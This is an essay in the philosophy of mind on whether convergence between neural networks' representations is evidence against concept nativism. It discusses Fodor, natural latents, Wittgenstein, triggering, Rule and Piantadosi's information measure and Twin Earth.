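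Another difficulty is that if the simulation gives every starting weight its own gene, evolution can write detailed knowledge directly into the network. The human genome has about three billion letters and the brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each connection separately. A simulation without a similar limit would make nativist adaptations easier to evolve than they were for our ancestors.

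*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018) reports that simulated evolution gave networks strong biases that work through learning, rather than simply fixing their behaviour in advance. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) studied how selection could give networks a structure that improves learning. The journal eLife judged that work useful but its evidence incomplete.

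Such experiments could at least allow either kind of endowment to evolve. But the experimenter still chooses the environment, and that choice may largely determine the outcome. Selection will tend to build in ways of detecting predators if they stay the same for thousands of generations, but it will favour birds that learn quickly if the predators change every generation, as Grimmer's do. We could learn about human concepts from the results only to the extent that the simulated world varied in the ways our ancestors' world did.

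## The world, or a human record of the world

Even if the data explain the agreement between networks better than anything built into the networks does, Premise 3 still needs an inference from the data to the world, because people chose what to photograph and write about. Image and text collections also often come from the same parts of the web, which is why Koepke and colleagues consider broad agreement between image and text models unsurprising.

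Human choices affect the record even before anyone points a camera. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, note that ordinary cameras record only light of about 380 to 780 nanometres, the range human eyes detect. Photographers usually shoot from human eye level, and compression discards details people rarely notice.

Whether networks learn from the world or from a human record of it matters for nativism, because the people who made the record already had concepts. If some of those concepts are innate, a network could learn them from the record, and agreement between networks would be evidence about human minds as much as about dogs and trees. Ramidi and Scharp similarly worry that convergence may reflect how the human brain organizes any input it gets.

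### The realist reading

On the realist reading, learners agree because the world has its own divisions and the learners find them. Huh and colleagues lean toward this reading. Landau and Keren (2026) point out in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories reveal more and more of the world's structure. If scientists working separately keep arriving at the same theory, a natural explanation is that the theory is roughly true.

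The philosopher Larry Laudan objected in 1981 that a theory can succeed for a long time and still be wrong about what exists. Physicists once explained much about light with the ether, a medium that turned out not to exist. The objection applies to networks too, and most of the networks in these comparisons have a further weakness because they learned from a fixed collection of data, whereas scientists who doubt a theory can run new experiments.

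Landau and Keren also describe a weaker reading, on which models converge on the statistical structure of whatever produces their observations. This leaves open whether that structure comes from nature or human habit. Ramidi and Scharp accept that representations share a structure, take no position on whether it is accurate, and reject the claim that it captures the most fundamental level of reality. One of their reasons is that the word "dragon" is close to the words for serpents and monsters in both English and Portuguese, and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of serpents, but there are no real dragons to explain this. Huh and colleagues' derivation does not cover such words, because it assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world.

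Premise 3 requires only the second claim, since dogs can be real without being fundamental. But the dragon example still counts against a general version of the premise. If networks agree about dragons, it's because people have told stories and drawn pictures of them.

Plato is an awkward philosopher for an empiricist to cite, because he believed in innate knowledge. He held that the soul already knows the Forms, the ideal originals of things, and that experience only reminds it of them.

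### Natural abstractions

The most precise version of realism comes from the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, whose *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an abstraction as a summary of whatever information in one part of the world matters far away from it. Someone waiting for a train needs to know its position and speed, but not the arrangement of its atoms. The hypothesis is that such short summaries are widely available, that most human concepts are such summaries, and that learners with very different designs will converge on roughly the same ones.

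Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one learner's summary must be recoverable from another's. Each learner explains its observations with a latent variable, which is something it infers but doesn't observe. A latent variable Λ is natural over two observations, X₁ and X₂, if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)
Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

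Mediation means that once a learner knows Λ, the first observation provides no further information about the second. Redundancy means that a learner can work out Λ from either observation alone, using some rule f₁ for the first or f₂ for the second.

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of trick coin. One kind lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Someone draws a coin and flips it in two batches of eleven. The kind of coin meets the mediation condition, because a learner who knows the kind can't improve its predictions for the second batch by looking at the first. It also nearly meets the redundancy condition, and the theorem allows for small errors. Guessing the kind from the majority result in either batch is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. If each batch were a single flip, the guess would be wrong one time in ten, and redundancy would fail.

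Suppose that Alice thinks of the coin in terms of its kind. Bob has the same expectations about the flips but uses a different latent variable, such as his memory of the whole first batch. If Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition, it must contain all the information that the two batches share. They share the kind of coin, so anyone who knows Bob's variable can work out Alice's. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds for every such variable Bob might use, and that only natural latents have this guarantee. Their example from physics is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Widely separated chunks of the gas have the same temperature, and their other details are independent of one another.

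The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the probabilities of their observations and on how to divide them into parts. This assumption is the weak point for Premise 3. If the observations are photographs, the theorem applies to what the photographs have in common, and a habit shared by all photographers could meet both conditions just as a fact about dogs could. Natural latents also don't always exist, so how many of our concepts correspond to one is an empirical question.

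An online introduction to the idea, also called *Natural Latents*, applies the conditions to dogs. A single dog may have three legs, so a large group is a more reliable guide to what dogs are generally like. A reader objected in the comments that assembling a group of dogs already requires the concept DOG. The reply was that a learner can work out both together, as clustering programs do. The learner guesses what the groups are like, sorts the animals accordingly, revises its guess from the sorted animals, and repeats. This deals with the circularity, but someone still has to choose which properties to record, so the reply depends on the same groups appearing under many different choices.

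### The practice reading

*Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that networks converge and that kernels can be used to measure this, but denies that the mathematics supports realism. Huh and colleagues' derivation compares items only by their relations to one another, and its result is a statistic about how often things occur together in the data. The mathematics doesn't require us to assume a reality behind that statistic.

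The alternative comes from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose standard example was the concept of a game. As *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) recounts, board games, card games, athletic competitions and solitary amusements share no single feature, only overlapping similarities such as rules, competition and skill. Wittgenstein called this family resemblance. *Reality and Practice* interprets the categories that networks learn in the same way, as useful compressions with no shared essence. On this reading, representations of images and text match because human practice connects the two, and the geometry that networks converge on reflects a changing practice at one point in time.

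A small example shows how practice could produce agreement. Suppose the beach and the high street in a seaside town get the same weather, which is sunny half the time. Suppose also that sunny beaches, rainy beaches, sunny streets and rainy streets are equally common scenes. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of beach and sun, the measure in Huh and colleagues' derivation, is then zero:

ln [0.25 / (0.5 × 0.5)] = 0

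But people photograph the sunny beach three times as often as each of the other scenes. Half the photographs then show a sunny beach, two thirds show a beach, and two thirds show sun, so in the photographs

PMI(beach, sun) = ln [(1/2) / (2/3 × 2/3)] ≈ 0.12
PMI(street, sun) = ln [(1/6) / (1/3 × 2/3)] ≈ −0.29

If people write about the four scenes in the same proportions as they photograph them, an image network and a text network will both represent sun as closer to beaches than to streets. The two networks could agree perfectly even though beaches and streets are sunny equally often.

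Landau and Keren reach a related conclusion from Fodor's disjunction problem, which is to explain which of the things that trigger a state the state represents. For example, both dogs and horses in poor light might trigger the same state. Agreement between networks doesn't solve the problem, because two networks may respond in the same way to all of these triggers. Every dog in a collection of photographs is also a dog that someone thought worth photographing, so a similarity score on that collection can't show whether a network has learned to represent dogs or only dogs that someone thought worth photographing. Landau and Keren suggest studying how the rest of the network uses the state, since on several theories of content this helps determine what the state represents.

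### The perspectival reading

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll held that every organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick's *Umwelt* consists of heat gradients, and a bat's consists of echoes. Koepke and colleagues describe image and text models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, because the models agree on broad categories but not on details. On this view, a similarity score measures how well one model's representation translates into the other's, not how far both have converged on a single final representation.

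This is compatible with realism about what the models represent. A road map and a geological map of the same county can both be accurate. But if there are many accurate maps, the world doesn't determine which one a learner will draw. Convergence would then fail to show that the world fixes our concepts, even if every concept corresponded to something real.

Some concepts seem to depend more directly on the perceiver. Ramidi and Scharp recall John Locke's experiment in which a person warms one hand, cools the other and puts both in water at room temperature. The water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. A network that learns HOT from people's descriptions may be learning about human skin as well as water.

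Another version of the perspectival reading concerns scale. People mostly photograph and write about things they can see, hold or use, so the data contain far more examples of chairs than of molecules or galaxies. Networks trained only on simulations of folding proteins might form categories with no counterpart in ordinary photographs. Combining these kinds of data would cover a wider range of scales, but human instruments and interests would still determine what the data included.

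Temperature, which Wentworth and Lorell treat as a clear example of a natural latent, is a good test of this argument. The speed of one molecule is very weak evidence of a gas's temperature. So temperature meets the redundancy condition for large chunks of gas but not for single molecules, and whether it counts as natural depends on the scale of the observations. It still isn't a human invention, because bacteria and thermometers also respond to matter in chunks of many molecules, and temperature affects both.

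### DOG and WEEKEND

Realists can answer both rival readings by arguing that the world constrains human practice. Ramidi and Scharp quote Anders Søgaard, who explains that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together in our experience. People who describe a hike mention mountains, trails and camping because that is what they encountered. Ramidi and Scharp explain convergence similarly, although they say that the data reflect the world as humans experience it. *Reality and Practice* also allows that physical constraints affect practice. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much of a given concept comes from nature and how much from human activity.

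Natural similarities among dogs seem to largely fix the concept DOG. Animals that bark also have similar skeletons, teeth and DNA, and they can breed with one another, regardless of what people choose to photograph. Someone who recorded quite different properties, such as smell or blood chemistry, would probably still group the same animals together.

But human practice may determine how DOG relates to other concepts. Dogs are much more closely related to wolves than to cats, yet people keep dogs and cats as pets, photograph them on sofas and write about them together. A network that places dogs nearer to cats than to wolves may have learned more about how people live with these animals than about their ancestry. Measures of representational agreement compare exactly these relations, so a high score may reflect both a natural category and the way human practice relates it to other concepts.

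The concept WEEKEND is set mostly by convention. The Earth's rotation gives us days, but nothing in astronomy requires a seven-day week or a two-day rest. Governments can also move the weekend. In 2022, the United Arab Emirates changed its official weekend from Friday and Saturday to Saturday and Sunday.

Yet WEEKEND meets Wentworth and Lorell's conditions about as well as DOG does. In most cities, you can tell whether it is the weekend from either road traffic or office electricity use. Apart from the effects of holidays and the weather, someone who already knows it's the weekend learns little about one from the other. A commenter on *Natural Latents* made a similar point about cakes, arguing that natural latents can describe what made-up categories have in common as well as they describe heat. Meeting the two conditions therefore doesn't show that a concept comes from nature.

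People's working habits are part of the world too, so a realist can still claim that the data track something real. But "the world" then includes whatever people decide to do, and a learner with data from a society with different habits would acquire different concepts. Agreement about DOG is some evidence that any learner with enough information about animals would form the concept, while agreement about WEEKEND is evidence only about learners whose data come from societies that have weekends.

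### Data that people didn't select

The readings make different predictions about networks trained on other kinds of data. Suppose engineers trained a network on pictures from cameras triggered at random times and places. If the realist is right, the network should still form categories such as DOG, and these should match the categories of networks trained on ordinary photographs. If agreement comes mostly from human practices, it should fall, especially for arrangements such as dogs next to cats. Text from societies with little contact would provide a similar test, since WEEKEND should vary much more than DOG. On the perspectival reading, changing the kind of sensor or the scale of observation should reduce agreement even if culture stays the same.

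Some studies come close to these tests. Raugel and colleagues' networks became more brain-like when trained on satellite and microscope images, which aren't everyday photographs, but the networks' shared design may explain that result.

Ramidi and Scharp's survey includes a study in which Satiyabooshan Murugaboopathy and colleagues compared satellite images of neighbourhoods with descriptions of them that a language model produced from memory. After the researchers fitted a mapping between the two sets of vectors, the median cosine similarity was about 0.60. This favours the realist a little, because a satellite photographs whatever is below it and no photographer picked out the interesting parts of each neighbourhood. However, the fitting method picks up whatever the two sets have in common, and neighbourhoods are themselves products of human practice.

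Smell provides better evidence for realism. Ritesh Kumar and colleagues found that chemically similar molecules tend to get similar descriptions, such as "citrus" or "woody". A program that used only the molecules' chemical properties predicted the category of description with a score of about 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. How people talk about smells doesn't affect a molecule's structure, so the descriptions must partly follow the chemistry. Because the score is well below 1, convention and differences in how people perceive smells could also matter a good deal.

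Comparisons between languages are less informative than they look. Programs have matched English words with Italian and Spanish ones without a dictionary, using only how the words in each language relate to one another. Another method worked for English and Finnish, which belong to different language families. But English and Finnish speakers share much of their culture, including a Saturday and Sunday weekend. Text from Egypt, where Sunday is an ordinary working day, would be a better test. The word for Sunday should be closer to the words for work and school there than in English text, while the words closest to the word for dog should change less.

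Comparing people with other species is a way to remove the influence of human language. Radoslaw Cichy and colleagues showed that the geometry of people's brain activity in response to 92 pictures of objects was related to the geometry of recordings from macaque visual cortex. Macaques don't write captions or take photographs, so human practice can't be the whole explanation for the match. But people and macaques inherited similar eyes and brains from common ancestors, which might explain the match just as well as the objects do.

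Ramidi and Scharp propose a cleaner experiment in a simulated world. The experimenter would know the real structure of that world and could check whether networks trained on separate pictures and descriptions recover it. The experimenter could also change how the simulated photographers and writers choose their subjects while leaving the world as it is. For example, the photographers and writers in the seaside town could stop favouring the sunny beach. If both networks then no longer represented sun as closer to beaches than to streets, their earlier agreement on that point must have come from how subjects were chosen and not from the weather.

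## What a concept nativist can accept

If these experiments showed that networks agree mainly because their data track the world, as the realist holds, Jerry Fodor could accept the result and still deny that anyone learns a primitive concept. Nativists who believe in a great deal of learning could accept it too, for different reasons.

### Triggering

Fodor used "triggering" for a process in which experience makes a concept available without being evidence for it. Rule and Piantadosi explain that, on the 1981 version of his view, an organism's biology determines which primitive concepts it can have and which experiences will trigger them. Fodor pointed out that classical empiricists needed the same mechanism for their sensory primitives. On their account, people get the concept RED by seeing red things, not by inferring it from evidence.

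A triggered concept still depends on the world, because a child who never encounters the trigger never gets the concept. Children who encounter the same triggers get the same concepts. If concepts are triggered, then, learners with the same data should come to agree, and learners with different data may not. This is the same pattern that is taken as a sign of learning in the argument from convergence.

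A better sign of learning is that the content of the experience is related to the content of what the learner acquires. A trigger can be unrelated to what it produces, as in Rule and Piantadosi's example of someone who acquires SATURN on first seeing a swan. In training, however, each photograph changes a network's weights in a way that depends on what the photograph contains. When Dujmović and colleagues put a telltale pixel in every photograph, their network learned to use it. In *Learning Matters*, Margolis and Laurence (2011) suggest three marks of typical learning: the environment causes a change in the learner, the mechanism has the function of responding in that way, and the experience is related in content to the result. Training a classifier has all three, if a program can have the function its designer gave it. We know this from how training works, and comparing two trained networks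 adds no further evidence.

### How doorknobs lead to DOORKNOB

This connection in content between a concept and the experiences that lead to it is a problem for Fodor. If people acquire DOORKNOB by a process that has nothing to do with evidence, why do they get it from doorknobs? In *The Language of Thought*, he had stressed that the connection isn't arbitrary, and had even doubted that a theory radically at odds with induction could explain it.

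Stainton and Viger (2000), in a review of Fodor's 1998 book *Concepts*, illustrate the problem with antibodies. An antibody fits a particular bacterium, and a person can get the antibody by encountering that bacterium. But babies also get antibodies from their mothers' milk, and patients get them from injections. In contrast, nobody acquires the concept CARBURETOR by drinking milk. Theories of learning have a simple explanation, which Fodor couldn't use: carburetors are a good source of information about carburetors, and milk isn't.

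Fodor's answer in *Concepts* is about what doorknobs are. He holds that having a concept means being "locked" to a property, so that things with the property reliably bring the concept to mind. Being a doorknob, he says, is having the property that "minds like ours" lock to after experience with typical doorknobs. So it is no coincidence that experience with doorknobs leads to the concept DOORKNOB, just as it is no coincidence that poisons make people ill, since making people ill is what makes something a poison. He didn't extend this to things like gold and viruses, which are what they are because of how they affect other things, whatever their effect on us.

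The answer guarantees that the concept DOORKNOB matches doorknobs, but it doesn't explain how a brain gets from a few typical doorknobs to a state that responds to doorknobs in general. Margolis and Laurence parody it with a theory that children who hear English come to speak it because English sentences are, by nature, the things that cause minds like ours to speak English.

Convergence bears on how many kinds of mind count as "minds like ours." If only creatures with human brains grouped doorknobs together, the human endowment would explain much of that grouping. But if networks with a very different endowment also grouped them after training without labels, many kinds of mind would be enough like ours, and an empiricist could accept Fodor's answer.

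Scholars also dispute whether Fodor was still a nativist by this point. Cowie, in *Mad Dog Nativism*, takes *Concepts* to retract his radical nativism, and Fodor himself wrote in the book that there may be no innate ideas after all. Stainton and Viger doubt that he can deny both that concepts are innate and that they are learned. If a single red thing is enough to lock a mind to redness, the mind must already have been disposed to respond that way to red things, and on Fodor's theory such a disposition amounts to having RED. If locking takes several encounters, something has to build up between them, and Fodor himself uses the words "inductions" and "generalize" to describe this process.

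### Stereotypes first, concepts second

Fodor's last account, in *LOT 2* (2008), describes two stages in acquiring a concept. A person first learns a stereotype, a statistical summary of what things of some kind are usually like. For doorknobs, it might include being round, made of metal and at hand height. A brain process then turns the stereotype into a concept. Fodor insists that this second stage is just something that brains like ours do, and that it isn't inference or even computation.

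Fodor suggests that the process might work through attractors, which are states that a system settles into from any nearby state, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. A stereotype close enough to an attractor would settle into the matching concept. Rule and Piantadosi note that Fodor took the initial layout of the attractors to be innate but left open whether maturation and learning could change it.

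On this account, Fodor could classify nearly everything that researchers have compared as stereotypes, because a network's vectors summarise the statistics of its training data. He could agree that shared data makes networks converge, while denying that any of them has acquired a concept. That amounts to rejecting Premise 4. He distinguishes stereotypes from concepts because stereotypes, unlike concepts, don't combine. For instance, the stereotype of a brown cow can't be derived from the stereotypes of a brown thing and a cow. Rule and Piantadosi reply that recent work with vectors partly addresses this problem.

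Margolis and Laurence raise a dilemma for the first stage. If Fodor's hypothesis-testing argument rules out learning a concept, it should also rule out learning a stereotype. If people can learn stereotypes some other way, perhaps they can learn concepts that way too. Neural networks make the second option more attractive, because they acquire statistical summaries without considering explicit hypotheses about them.

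The second stage does not easily explain how people acquire different concepts that share a stereotype. Many people have almost the same stereotype for gerbils and hamsters, but someone can acquire GERBIL without HAMSTER. A person can also get a concept such as HEDGE FUND from a verbal explanation, before forming any stereotype. Stainton and Viger had already raised another difficulty for a two-stage version of the 1998 theory. If the doorknob stereotype doesn't contain the concept DOORKNOB, it is unclear why it should lead to DOORKNOB rather than SUSHI, so the original problem has only moved to a later stage.

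Agreement between seeds does not by itself show whether the endowment or the data sets the attractors. Training a network is also a kind of settling, since the weights move downhill on the objective L. But L is calculated from the data, so changing the data moves the low points, whereas Fodor's attractors are in place before any data arrives. Suppose one simple learner settles on the average of the numbers it receives, and another has built-in attractors at 10 and 20 and settles on whichever is nearer to that average. Each starts from a random number that has no effect on where it ends up, so both learners would show perfect agreement between seeds.

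| Average of the data | Learner without built-in attractors | Learner with attractors at 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 14 | 14 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 20 |

Copies of either learner that receive the same data will agree perfectly, whatever their seeds. Only changing the data gradually can distinguish the two designs. The first learner's answer then changes with the data, while the second's stays the same and eventually jumps. Agreement between seeds shows that the process has stable end points, but not where they come from.

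The addition networks of Fu and colleagues behaved more like the first learner, since they learned different cycles when switched to base 15. Human colour concepts look like a mixture. Margolis and Laurence report that people in different cultures pick very similar best examples of the basic colours but draw the boundaries between colours in different places. The best examples might be built-in attractors, or they might reflect the eyes all people share. The boundaries vary with the local language, so they can't come from a fixed brain process acting on the same stereotypes.

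### Already in the space of weights

Fodor could also have given a reply that doesn't depend on how a learner gets from experience to a concept. Since training only moves a network within the space of weights its architecture allows, he could say that the data select a concept from a stock the endowment already supplies. Convergence would then show only that the same data tend to select the same concept.

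Rule and Piantadosi agree that learning doesn't enlarge the space, but they deny that this makes every concept innate. Their argument has three steps.

Rule and Piantadosi begin with expressive power, the range of things a system can represent. A Turing-universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, and it can be very simple. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white squares with eight rules, each of which sets a square's next colour from its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Rule and Piantadosi argue that human minds are universal too, partly because people can learn such systems and reason about them. If concepts are computations, a universal mind can already express every one of them, so acquiring a concept can't mean gaining expressive power. Fodor's proof that learning can't increase expressive power is then irrelevant to whether people learn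 concepts.

Real minds also have limited memory, and because of that limit, learning does extend what they can express. Suppose a mind can combine at most five symbols at once. It can't express a concept that needs six. But if it groups the six into two chunks of three and gives each chunk its own symbol, it needs to combine only two. Fodor knew about such limits and set them aside as theoretically uninteresting. Rule and Piantadosi think this was a mistake, since every actual learner has limited memory.

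This step doesn't apply directly to A and B, because a classifier with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of operations and so isn't Turing-universal. Some concepts may therefore lie outside its space. The other two steps don't need universality.

In his 1981 argument, Fodor assumed that most lexical concepts have no parts. Rule and Piantadosi accept that few can be defined in terms of other concepts. But if DACHSHUND is a computation, it must consist of simpler computations, and these needn't be concepts, just as a computer file consists of bits rather than smaller files. We may have no words for such parts, which would explain why the verb "paint" is so hard to define. A learner could build new concepts from them without starting with thousands of innate concepts. Rule and Piantadosi concede that this doesn't answer the 2008 version of Fodor's argument, which also covers concepts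 with parts.

For that they rely on the last step, which makes possession of a concept a matter of degree:

degree of possession of c = T(c) − R(c)

T(c) is the total information, in bits, needed to specify the concept c, and R(c) is the part the learner has to extract from the environment to select c. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

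Rule and Piantadosi's illustration is a set of word processors that can all produce the text of *The Hobbit*, about 587,000 bits. With an ordinary keyboard, the typist supplies almost all of that information. A second program has a button that inserts the whole book, so the user supplies almost nothing. A third has 19 unlabelled buttons, one for each chapter. These can be pressed in 19! possible orders, so the user has to supply log₂ 19!, or about 57 bits. A fourth has a button for each of the book's roughly 4,850 sentences. Rule and Piantadosi say the user must then supply 36,316 bits, but they seem to have used natural logarithms here. The figure in bits is about 52,400, so the program contains about 91 per cent of the book's information, not the 94 per cent they give.

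Each of these programs contains *The Hobbit* in the sense that it could produce the book, but the one with only a keyboard contains almost no information about it. Similarly, an untrained network's space of weights contains settings that recognise cats, but the network has very little of the information needed to select one.

The word processor example also shows why agreement can't measure what was innate. Everyone who presses the single button gets the same text, and so does everyone who copies the same edition on a keyboard. The two cases differ in how much the user has to put in, which corresponds to how much experience a learner needs. Indigo buntings, which are migratory birds, learn to navigate after observing the night sky a few times, so Rule and Piantadosi conclude that the birds have most of the required representation beforehand. A person learning the concept CARBURETOR from scratch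 gets nearly all of the information from outside.

The formula also provides an answer to Fodor's objection that hypothesis testing only changes beliefs about concepts the learner already has. Selecting a hypothesis that has probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. If evidence raises the probability from 1/1,024 to 1/2, selecting the hypothesis takes one bit instead of ten. A rational change in belief therefore makes the concept easier to select, which on this account is a way of acquiring it.

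### What the nativist can say back

The philosopher Georges Rey has defended a Fodorian position on which people innately possess every concept they could ever form. He says that experience only makes some of these concepts manifest, and so available for use in thought. On this view, learning can increase the power a mind has in practice, but not the range of what it could mean. The psychologist Susan Carey replied that this makes the claim "unproblematic, but empty". Nobody denies that people had the potential to form the concepts they later form. A nativist can keep the weight-space objection on these terms, but an empiricist would then no longer reject it.

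A more promising response is to accept that possession comes in degrees and argue about particular cases. For number or agency, R(c) may be low because evolution has already supplied most of the information. Rule and Piantadosi say their account is compatible with such innate systems. The nativist can also ask for measurements, since nobody has measured T(c) for a human concept. Two ways of measuring it are guaranteed only to agree within a constant, which could be large compared with the information in a single concept.

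The nativist could also deny that a concept is just a computation. Rule and Piantadosi leave open what gives a concept its content. On Fodor's theory, a concept gets its content from a connection to things outside the mind. A mind that could carry out every possible computation might still lack the concept ZEBRA if none of those computations were connected to zebras.

### The same network on Twin Earth

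According to causal theories of content, the world determines what concepts are about. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, describes a strict version, informational semantics, on which content consists entirely of lawful relations between minds and the world. Horsey thinks certain rules of inference also contribute. If a theory of this kind is right, the world fixes concepts in the constitutive sense, whether or not any two learners converge.

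On these theories, people can share a concept even when they represent its object very differently. Fodor's example is the ancient Greeks, who could think about stars even though they believed stars were holes in the fabric of the heavens. A Greek and a modern astronomer would presumably represent stars as close to very different things, so a similarity measure based on neighbours would give them a low score. Both concepts would still be about stars, so shared content doesn't require similar representations.

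They aren't sufficient either, as a 1975 thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggests. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the liquid in its rivers and lakes is XYZ, a different chemical from H₂O that looks and tastes like water. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry of water, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have had the same thoughts running through their heads. But Putnam held that the word "water" referred to H₂O when the person on Earth used it and to XYZ when the duplicate did.

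We can repeat the Twin Earth thought experiment with a classifier. One programmer trains a network on photographs of Earth, including many of lakes. A programmer on Twin Earth trains a network with the same design and seed on photographs that match the first set pixel for pixel. Both training programs do the same arithmetic, so the two networks end up with identical weights. They agree perfectly on every measure, including the strictest, which matches individual units. But if a unit that responds to lakes represents anything beyond the photographs, on a causal theory it represents water in one network and XYZ in the other. No test images could distinguish these two networks, although a wider set of images did reveal the difference between Dujmović and colleagues' networks.

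Internal similarity can still be relevant to concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that someone can be surprised to learn that George Orwell was Eric Blair, which suggests that there are two concepts of the same man, each presenting him differently. Fodor located such differences in the head, and agreement between networks might be evidence about that part of a concept, but it isn't evidence about what the concept refers to.

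### Innate systems that learn

Margolis and Laurence use Fodor's own theory of content to argue that people can learn even primitive concepts. Suppose a child sees some zebras and stores their shape, stripes and way of moving under a new mental symbol. The child also tends to think that animals of a kind share a hidden nature that explains how they look. A horse painted with stripes may activate the symbol at first, but the child will stop applying it after learning that the animal is a horse. The symbol's link to horses therefore depends on its link to zebras, and not the other way round, which is what Fodor's theory requires for the symbol to mean zebra.

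The child never tests a hypothesis about what ZEBRA means, and the new concept isn't made up of other concepts. If that is right, learning can expand what a mind can think. Fodor objected that learning facts about zebras and acquiring the concept are different things, since a lucky bump on the head could supply the same beliefs. Margolis and Laurence answer that a few freak cases don't show that concept learning is impossible.

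They nevertheless call themselves nativists, and they defended the view at length in *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024). They think people learn the vast majority of their concepts, but with the help of many domain-specific mechanisms, such as the child's expectation that animals have hidden natures. They also think some concepts are innate, and their candidates include concepts related to objects, causes, number, goals, danger and kinship. Carey (2011), in *Precis of the origin of concepts*, similarly holds that some conceptual representations are innate, but that later development goes well beyond them.

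Most of the convergence found so far doesn't threaten this kind of nativism. Its proponents think people acquire the concept ZEBRA from zebras, so they can accept that shared data leads networks to similar representations of zebras, dogs and lorries. They can even explain some convergence better than their opponents can. Margolis and Laurence describe the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's finding that cultures use only a small part of the range of supernatural beings people could imagine. The successful ones, such as talking trees, tend to fit our ordinary expectations about some kind of thing except for one striking violation. Talking trees don't exist, so they can't have caused the agreement between cultures. Boyer attributes it to innate systems of inference that people everywhere share.

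Convergence would count against Margolis and Laurence if it involved concepts on their list, in learners that had no special machinery for acquiring them. Suppose engineers built networks with different architectures, objectives and learning rules, checked that none of these was designed for objects, number or agents, and gave each network roughly the sights and sounds that an infant gets in its first months. The data would have no labels or captions, since those come from people who already have the concepts. If the networks all came to treat a toy behind a screen as still there, or to match three drumbeats with three dots regardless of the dots' size, a domain-general endowment would be enough for something like OBJECT or THREE. The networks would also have to use these distinctions in new situations, because a unit that only responds to three dots could be an accident of random weights.

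The opposite result would favour the nativists. The networks might disagree about which things are agents until engineers gave them all a small bias towards treating things that start moving by themselves as a special category. If they then agreed after little experience, their agreement would be due mostly to a domain-specific part of the endowment.

After the first result, a nativist could still argue that children acquire these concepts in a different way. If infants showed an ability before having the experience that the networks needed to learn it, the way the networks learn couldn't explain it. A nativist would find it hardest to dismiss networks that acquired the concepts in the same order as children, from a similar amount of experience, and made the same mistakes along the way.
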